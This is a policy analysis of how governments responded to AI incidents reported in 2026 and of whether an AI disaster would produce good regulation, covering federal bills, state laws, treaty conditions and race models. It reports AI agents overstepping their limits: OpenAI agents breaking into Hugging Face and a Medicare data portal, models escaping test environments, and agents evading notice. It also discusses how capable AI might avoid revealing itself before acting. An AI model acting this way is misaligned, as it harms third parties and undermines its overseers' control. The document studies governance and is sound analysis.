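OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, was asking Congress for a law. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, set out a plan to lobby for mandatory national safety requirements and for global standards, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". The company may have been sincere, but it also had reasons to want a part in writing the rules. It faced a Senate inquiry, and several states were passing their own laws. Khanal and colleagues predicted something like this in describing big technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs".

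On 29 September, fifteen days after his "HOAX" post, Trump signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It promises independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States was sticking to self-regulation.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when a White House task force, the SI Force, agreed on deadlines with the companies. By the end of the year, each company must hire an external auditor and set up a team to monitor the safety of its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force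 Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The nuclear industry's self-policing worked partly because a federal regulator could close a plant, but these auditors will have no such regulator behind them.

### Incidents disclosed late

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By November the government was planning tougher rules.

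More disclosures followed, and by 16 October OpenAI had published nineteen cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Legislators who introduced bills in July therefore knew about only some of what had happened that spring.

The December disclosure was that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet by keeping data secret. On 2 December, after the companies disclosed the weaknesses, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards, as Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had told the US government first, were keeping their methods secret and saw no immediate threat to the public.

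These events can be scored against Thomas Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

| Event | Sudden? | Rare? | Harmful? | Concentrated on a place or group? | Known to public and officials together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Yes | Yes | Only potentially | No, it concerned software everywhere | Partly; Anthropic chose when to announce it |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Yes | Yes, as far as people knew | Somewhat, with a risk of worse | Yes, one company | Mostly, though details emerged for months |
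| Medicare breach, June | Yes | Less so by the time it was disclosed | Slightly | Yes, one country's health system | No; OpenAI knew long before the government |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, December | Yes | Yes | Only potentially | No, it concerned the whole internet | No; the US government knew first |

The Medicare breach does not meet the last criterion, even if Australian officials and the public learned of it at almost the same time, because OpenAI could prepare its account first. The cryptographic weaknesses don't meet it either, but there was a better reason to delay publishing the details, since releasing them immediately could have helped attackers.

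The Hugging Face break-in comes closest to a focusing event, but its main victim was a technology company. It left no bereaved families to lobby Congress for months, as the 2025 collision over Washington did. Mythos Preview scores much lower, yet it preceded the larger change at the White House. Four events are too few to test Birkland's theory, but among these four, higher scores didn't go with bigger responses.

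### The midterms and the December bills

Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. Lieu became chair of the House Democratic caucus. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he wants to pass his bill in the lame duck session, before the new Congress meets. Before the election, he urged his party's leaders to create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House.

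Within a month of the vote, members had put forward two new bills, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues explain how the bills differ.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under both bills, independent organisations would test the models.

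The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after eighteen months, or in mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

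*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) shows how the sponsors used the incidents. Jacobs, a Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules while "their own models break out of test environments". Don Beyer, another Democrat, cited "recent AI incidents" and experts' warnings. Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican sponsor, mentioned neither the incidents nor the warnings. She argued that companies should show "they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use, and that states should stay free to set their own safeguards.

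None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In July, supporters of the original FRONTIER Act were still promising one national standard in place of fifty. Dropping that promise removes an objection that both Democrats and conservatives like Roy had raised. But it may also have lost the bill support, because a single national standard was one of the main things it offered companies. Obernolte, who sponsored the first version, has not signed on to the revised one.

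### Which responses bind anyone

The strictest proposals of 2026 bind nobody yet, and the year's new rules mostly came from states.

| Response | Date | Who must obey it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| White House influence over model releases | From June | Companies can refuse a request, but not an export control |
| AI Kill Switch Act; FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | July to December | Nobody, because none is law |
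| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | September | State officials must prepare a system that starts in 2028 and 2029 |
| White House accord | September | Nobody can enforce it |
| California's suit against OpenAI | November | OpenAI must answer in court, and has to change only if it loses or settles |
| Australia's planned rules | November | Nobody yet |

Export controls are the closest thing to binding federal rules for AI releases, since the government can punish companies that break them. But Congress created them to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, so they suit some AI risks much better than others. They don't cover how a company should contain agents in its own tests.

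California's new law SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations by the start of 2028 to assess the risks of frontier models. A second new law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors a year later and is meant to stop unregistered firms from selling certain audits. Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, so the 2026 incidents can't have prompted them, but may have helped them pass.

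AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has followed California and New York in adopting a frontier AI law. All three laws focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. The Illinois bill predates both the June federal draft and the Hugging Face break-in, so it is further evidence that legislators can regulate AI before a major accident.

The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit may prove the most direct consequence of the break-in. A court can punish a company without waiting for Congress, and even a settlement could force OpenAI to change how it tests agents. A lawsuit can also uncover documents a company would rather keep private, as Ferdinand Pecora's subpoenas did in 1933. But a ruling would bind only OpenAI, and the case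 could take years.

### Accidents, capabilities, jobs or votes?

The break-in explains only some of this activity. It probably accounts for the timing of the Kill Switch Act, and the Senate inquiry and California lawsuit were direct responses to it. It can't explain the White House's change of course in the spring, which followed Mythos Preview.

The capability explanation also has a weakness. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as dangerous, so officials were reacting to a warning as well as to the model's capabilities. An equally large advance in translation would hardly have alarmed them. They seem to have reacted because the danger was easy to picture and concerned national security, which the administration already cared about.

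The election makes it hard to tell how much the incidents influenced lawmakers in the later months. Politicians in both parties were looking for popular positions in September, and by December Democrats were preparing to run Congress. Democrats might have introduced strong AI bills after winning even if no agent had broken into anything. Moran and Trahan both wrote about how their parties should campaign on AI in 2028. A poll for Transformer, the publication Hashim edits, found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown.

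One poll taken after the incidents can't show whether they changed anybody's mind. Voters could also want a slowdown because they are afraid of losing their jobs. That fear may explain why politicians think AI bills will be popular, but it doesn't explain why the three December bills are mainly about dangerous models rather than employment.

No single cause explains what lawmakers did in 2026. AI already had Washington's attention before OpenAI's agents attacked a company, but the attack gave legislators an example that was much easier to describe than a forecast. It also discredited the argument that companies could be trusted to contain their own agents.

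### Has Congress moved far, or not at all?

People who think small incidents are enough to bring regulation can point to how much changed in a year without a catastrophe. In January the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI, and in December the main federal bills left stronger state laws in place. By then the government had delayed the release of a commercial model, and a Republican was sponsoring a bill to let officials limit the growth of AI capabilities. The president, who had accused the AI industry's critics of spreading a hoax, had signed a safety agreement with the industry.

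People who think AI regulation needs a disaster can reply that Congress had still not passed a law regulating frontier AI. Legislators have had several opportunities to pass one, including Senate talks in September that involved the majority leader but produced no law before the election. The companies' promises to the White House are voluntary, and a future president could ignore them, just as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

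By early December, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face break-in, too little time to call the response a failure. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration sixty-nine days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but took twenty-six months to create the Federal Aviation Agency after the Grand Canyon collision. Researchers who follow the break-in for two years, as Birkland does with other events, cannot judge its effect until July 2028.

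The record so far fits the distinction between an agenda window and a decision window. By December the agenda window was clearly open, and several teams of legislators had used it to write detailed proposals. The decision window depends on getting a bill through the Senate, where most bills need sixty votes, so Democrats will need Republican support even after they take over. Trump could also veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

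Solender observes that Congress now cooperates across party lines mostly after crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws passed after the Capitol riot and during the pandemic. The link is loose for the first two laws, since neither crisis showed a need for new bridges, for example. But if Solender is right about the general pattern, a worse AI incident could bring in the missing Republican votes. The 2026 incidents can't test that, because they did little harm.

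## Would an AI disaster produce good rules, and can governments wait for one?

Some researchers expect a serious AI crisis to succeed where summits and draft bills have failed, and they want governments to get ready for it. Others think the public would misread a disaster, that companies would keep racing anyway, or that the disaster would come too late to help.

### Why a crisis might break the deadlock

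*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, makes the most detailed case for expecting a crisis to bring international rules. It argues that binding agreements between countries are currently close to impossible. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it gains little from international limits. China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to its models' weights. Most other countries want access to the technology more than they want to restrict it. Regulators also have far less money than the companies they would oversee. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, less than the major labs spend in a week.

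A crisis could change this by making inaction cost more than cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues think four factors decide whether lasting rules follow:

- *Framing*: officials and the public have to see the event as a shared threat, and not as one company's mistake.
- *Authority*: somebody whom others accept as legitimate has to be able to take quick decisions.
- *Pathways*: institutions have to exist already, because a crisis speeds up existing procedures but rarely creates new ones.
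- *Incentives*: the main players have to keep wanting the rules after the emergency ends.

The 2008 financial crisis had all four. It hit every major economy at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and the G20 were already in place to respond. COVID-19 had the scale and urgency, but governments argued about where the virus came from, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. The pandemic agreement its members later adopted left important commitments on vaccines and funding non-binding.

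The third case, WannaCry, was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files until the owner pays. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, which cancelled appointments and procedures. The attack cost the service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it the evening it began by buying a web address. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

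After the WannaCry attack, Britain centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. The attack led to very little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared response. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with helping states agree that hospitals and similar targets are off limits, but United Nations experts had already drawn up those norms by 2015.

Only one of the three crises produced much international coordination, and even then Basel III bound banks only in countries that adopted it. Three cases chosen for their variety can't show how often a crisis works. The account of American politics is also out of date. In March, the White House was still trying to shield AI companies from regulation, but it later began delaying the release of new models without any disaster to prompt it.

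### Would countries sign a treaty?

Past negotiations suggest that five conditions help a crisis lead to an international agreement. Chernobyl met all five and quickly led to two treaties.

| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | An AI disaster, judged from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An institution that rivals trust | The International Atomic Energy Agency, with the Soviet Union as a member | Weak: the UN has a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, but no body with comparable technical staff and treaty lawyers |
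| A clear cause | Fallout from one reactor | Varies: a company's records might identify an agent, but AI's part in a pandemic could stay hidden |
| Harm across borders | Fallout across Europe | Likely in a large cyberattack or pandemic, less so in an accident at one company |
| Aligned politics | The Soviet leader needed to repair his country's credibility | Weak: the United States and China treat AI as a contest |
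| A ready solution | Draft guidelines on reporting accidents and giving help | Partial: countries could copy the rules on reporting, but nobody has a proven way to verify limits on AI training |

An AI disaster would therefore be most likely to produce a promise to report serious incidents to other countries. Such a promise would cost little and need no inspections. Countries would find it much harder to agree on a limit on how powerful models may become, just as they found it hard to agree on the plan to rebuild old reactors after Fukushima.

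These conditions are a rough guide, since they come from a few famous cases that don't all fit. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole, so a clear cause helps but is not essential. Strong institutions and a major producer that wanted a deal may have made up for the uncertainty.

### Disasters that people explain away

Suppose a country's card payments fail for three days because an AI agent has been altering bank records. The first reports blame a faulty software update, and the next day a minister hints at foreign hackers. The company that runs the agent says a customer set it up wrongly. By the time investigators publish the real cause eight months later, most people have settled on an explanation and stopped following the story.

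Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues more generally that "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw about an event. By definition, a warning shot does little harm, so anyone who wants to dismiss it can say the danger was exaggerated. Many people dismissed the Bing chatbot's threats in 2023 this way, since the threats were funny because the chatbot could not carry them out. People who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot are promising to be convinced "by an event which convinces me of that risk".

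*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that favours halting frontier AI development, proposes conditions for an event to be persuasive. It would have to be sudden, surprise people and disrupt ordinary life. The public would also have to blame AI and, as a result, oppose building more of it. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, damaged no equipment, but it led to petrol queues, panic buying and White House involvement.

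An AI-assisted attack might still fail as a warning, because the obvious response is to use more AI. Companies would offer AI to find and fix security weaknesses after a cyberattack, or to design vaccines after an engineered pandemic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also expect this in *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that if a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping make a weapon, its developer might argue that a more intelligent model would have spotted the trick.

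Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to earlier signs of danger as "a collective shrug". That description was fair in August 2025 but is less fair now. The essay on existential risk lists other possible warning shots, including employees going public with their fears and AI finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Both had happened by December 2026. Congress responded with bills and the White House with a voluntary accord, but nobody stopped building more powerful models.

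Campaigners for an AI pause conclude from this that advocates need to explain the danger before anything happens, because an event persuades people who already have some idea of what it would mean. If advocates wait until after a disaster, other people will already have explained it.

### Why fear may not slow a race

Even a disaster that everybody understood might not slow competing developers. In the simplest version of the finance scholar David Tan's argument, a developer would suffer the same loss from a catastrophe whether it went first or second, so that loss doesn't affect its choice between the two. His full model, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds the cost of the project and lets the loser keep part of the prize.

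Two rivals, which could be companies or countries, are each deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system first. The system is worth *V* if it is safe, which has probability *π*, and deploying it costs *I*. If it is unsafe, both sides lose *D*. The side that follows receives a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: *L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

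Both payoffs contain the same term for the disaster, −(1 − *π*)*D*, because the follower suffers as much as the leader. Subtracting one payoff from the other removes it:

*L* − *F* = (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*

Going first therefore beats following whenever *V* is greater than *I* ÷ [(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however large *D* is. But the leader expects a profit only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] ÷ [(1 − *S*)*π*], which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where each side expects to lose by deploying but to lose more if its rival deploys first.

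Take a winner-takes-all race (*S* = 0) for a system worth $150 billion that costs $90 billion and has a 90 per cent chance of being safe.

| Expected payoff, in billions of dollars (invented numbers) | *D* = 100 | *D* = 900 | *D* = 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 35 | −45 | −855 |
| Follow | −10 | −90 | −900 |
| Advantage of going first | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The advantage grows with *D* if each side trusts its own system more than its rival's. For example, each side might think its own system is 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 per cent. If a warning shot then raised their estimate of *D* from $900 billion to $9 trillion, the advantage would rise from $135 billion to $945 billion.

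Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive. It expects to suffer the losses of war only if it attacks, so the prospect of a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In Tan's model, holding back protects nobody, because the rival deploys anyway.

Much of the result depends on that last assumption. The model compares leading with following and leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys, which would give both a payoff of zero. In a 2025 RAND Corporation model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon that includes this option, mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of disaster is high enough. With the invented numbers, a side that breaks an agreement to hold back gains $35 billion when *D* is $100 billion but loses $45 billion when *D* is $900 billion. In the second case, neither side wants to break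 the agreement as long as each trusts the other.

A warning shot could therefore help by making an agreement worth keeping, but countries would still need inspections, or something like them, to trust each other. Tan accepts that inspections could calm the early stages of a race, but thinks a country that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

The other important assumptions are that the winner takes nearly everything and that a disaster hurts both sides equally. The first is often false in ordinary commercial competition, since several companies can sell similar chatbots at a profit. The second would be false if an accident ruined only the company responsible, and a company's fear of causing one would then slow it down.

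Liability is meant to break the second assumption. If the leader alone must pay *X* when its system proves unsafe, its payoff falls by (1 − *π*)*X* and the follower's does not change. In the example with *D* at $900 billion, going first is no longer profitable once *X* reaches $450 billion. The leader would delay deployment until it benefits the two sides combined only if *X* equals 2*D*, or $1.8 trillion. Tan admits that nobody could put up that much.

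Tan proposes making developers deposit money before deployment. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. In his equations, however, the penalty applies only when the system is unsafe. A penalty that was certain to apply could be much smaller. In the example, $45 billion would be enough, which is still far more than the fines in existing state laws.

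Sharing the prize would also work. In the example, giving the follower a third of it would have the same effect as the $1.8 trillion liability. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after gaining an enormous advantage.

### Could leaders act to save themselves?

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks people who expect AI regulation to need a disaster are wrong to compare AI with oil spills or plane crashes. Politicians could usually wait for one of those before acting because it was unlikely to kill them, whereas a single AI failure could kill everyone, including them. Krueger argues that if politicians understood this, they would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. He points out that governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one.

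The nuclear comparison also counts against him, because the governments that grasped the danger responded by building the bomb. American scientists pressed for the bomb partly because they feared Germany would build one first. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament, but they could not agree on the terms and built tens of thousands of warheads. Leaders who treated AI like a war might do the same, as Tan's model predicts.

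A more common reply is that people become afraid and change their minds after something they can see or feel, and rarely because of an argument about the future. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point with a personal story. Its writer ignored the risks of an unhealthy habit until a routine blood test gave an alarming result, then changed almost at once.

But a blood test is a measurement, and it worked without a heart attack. The story supports the view that people need vivid evidence, such as a test result, a demonstration or even a convincing film. The ozone hole was evidence of this kind.

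The response to Mythos Preview gives Krueger some support, since the White House changed course before anyone was hurt. But leaders can act to save themselves only if they believe they are in danger, and President Trump's "HOAX" post suggests that he didn't believe he was.

### What governments could lose by waiting

A disaster might make governments willing to restrain AI after they had lost the ability to do so. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how this could happen. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants frontier AI development to stop, but the paper covers only whether governments could still stop it if they decided to.

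The plan he considers would ban training runs above a set amount of computation. Governments would move AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research into more efficient training, and inspect one another. The plan depends on the difficulty of hiding the perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 chips needed to train a frontier model. Running the finished model may take only a few chips, so preventing a dangerous model is much easier than controlling one that exists.

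Several trends could make the plan fail. Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more places. Researchers are learning to train one model across many small sites. They also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and estimates of the yearly improvement range from threefold to sixtyfold. If training a dangerous model took 100,000 chips today, it would take about 400 after five years at the slowest estimated rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the fastest.

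Once a dangerous model exists, deleting it may not help. Developers make many copies during training, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that no copies remain.

Barnett thinks governments could reverse some of these losses. In his view, they could overcome their own unwillingness to enforce an agreement, other countries' refusal to accept inspections, and the political influence of AI companies. A disaster might help with all three. But it would not help with better training methods or the release of a dangerous model, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse. After a disaster, governments could have public support to stop AI development but no practical way to do it.

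He concedes that nobody can say when the window will close, because nothing visible will mark the moment. He therefore wants governments to act early. But this uncertainty makes his claim hard to test, since somebody could say in any year that time was running out. His argument matters less to governments that want only liability rules or incident reporting, because neither requires them to know where every chip is.

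The first disaster might also kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first and give people time to shut it down. Any disaster that people survived would have to come from a weaker system, and the survivors might conclude that only weak or badly built systems were dangerous.

The essay *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that catastrophe without warning is less likely than people once assumed, partly because AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this view, because the agents were capable enough to attack another company but not to escape notice. Still, warnings from today's systems don't guarantee another one before people build a system they can't control. A survivable disaster could also use up the remaining time. A severe pandemic, for instance, would fully occupy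 governments while AI development continued.

### Rules made in a panic

Some people worry about the opposite, that a disaster would bring too much regulation. A frightened legislature might ban useful medical systems along with dangerous ones, or give the police powers that outlast the emergency. Surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the USA PATRIOT Act within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, according to the blogger gabsherm in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*.

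Yudkowsky and Soares draw hope from an even more troubling example. The American government overthrew the government of Iraq in response to the same attacks, although Iraq had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. But anyone else with a plan could use the disaster just as easily. Large AI companies, for example, might use it to promote licences that their smaller rivals could not afford.

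Roberta Romano describes a version of these dangers when she complains that legislators act before they know what went wrong. John Coffee replies that reformers who wait for calm get nothing, and his point applies here too. As a compromise, legislators could first pass narrow emergency powers, such as the power to suspend the system involved, and write the permanent rules after an investigation.

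A disaster can produce good rules only if investigators can find its cause. When a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers concluded that a wiring fault had probably started it and that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't learn from failures in this way, because nobody designs a model part by part. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

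This probably overstates the difficulty for lawmakers. After the July break-in, METR worked out how the agents had communicated and their apparent goals, and a law on containing agents needs little more than that. But investigators depend on logs, and Krueger has questioned whether these are sufficient and whether they could have been altered. Krueger has also noted how heavily OpenAI relies on AI to investigate its own agents. A law requiring developers to keep secure records would be most useful if it passed before the disaster.

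### What to prepare

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties now and adopt them when a crisis makes agreement possible. Countries would settle the main duties and technical language first and leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty for later. The drafts would come in separate parts so that negotiators could choose the ones that fit the crisis. They would also include "red lines", such as using AI to design biological weapons, that would trigger an agreed response if crossed.

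The paper's main precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down HFCs, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in refrigerators. American officials had a full draft ready years before enough governments supported it. This is good evidence for drafting early, but an odd choice for a paper about crises because no disaster preceded the amendment.

Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have a formal role and proper funding in an emergency. Governments would define in advance what counts as an emergency. They could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict a system, subject to the courts. Officials would rehearse these decisions and set up direct lines to rival governments, like the one Washington and Moscow opened after the Cuban missile crisis. Defining emergencies in advance would make the powers harder to abuse, but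 the definition might not cover the crisis that occurs.

The Pre-Positioning essay more modestly advises advocates to write short proposals and get to know the congressional staff who draft laws. In March 2020 a US commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity. Nine months later, investigators discovered that hackers had got into government networks through software made by SolarWinds. Congress drew heavily on the commission's work in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. As gabsherm admits, people inside government wrote most such proposals, so the example may make outside campaigners' chances look better than they are.

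Barnett recommends measures that have to start before any crisis. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and fund ways to tell from a chip's activity whether someone is training a model. They would also require companies to report what their models can do, and begin sharing some of this information with rival governments. Barnett thinks these measures would be a small burden compared with a halt, although small buyers might have to rent computing power instead of owning chips.

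These plans overlap a good deal, since inspectors and incident reports would be useful with or without a disaster. They conflict mainly over timing. Governments can draft a treaty and keep it unused for ten years, but if they start tracking chips ten years late, they can't expect to find them all.

### Is it wrong to hope for a disaster?

Some people who fear AI openly hope for a warning shot. Their view is usually similar to that of the executive in Stuart Russell's story, who thought a Chernobyl-scale disaster was better than the likely alternative. Someone can believe that without wanting anyone to die, just as a doctor can be glad that a patient's first heart attack was mild.

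Hoping for a disaster becomes harder to defend when it affects what people do. Someone who expects a disaster to convince sceptics has less reason to prevent it, report a fault or spend years trying to persuade them. The people it killed would not have agreed to be used as a lesson. Krueger imagines having to tell the public that experts knew of the danger but thought people too stupid to understand it until some of them had died.

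Wilkinson and colleagues avoid this problem by calling their approach "explicitly second-best" and saying that crises are not desirable. An AI executive, unlike a think tank, can act on the danger directly. An executive who privately expects a disaster could publish the evidence for it, support a law or delay a model.
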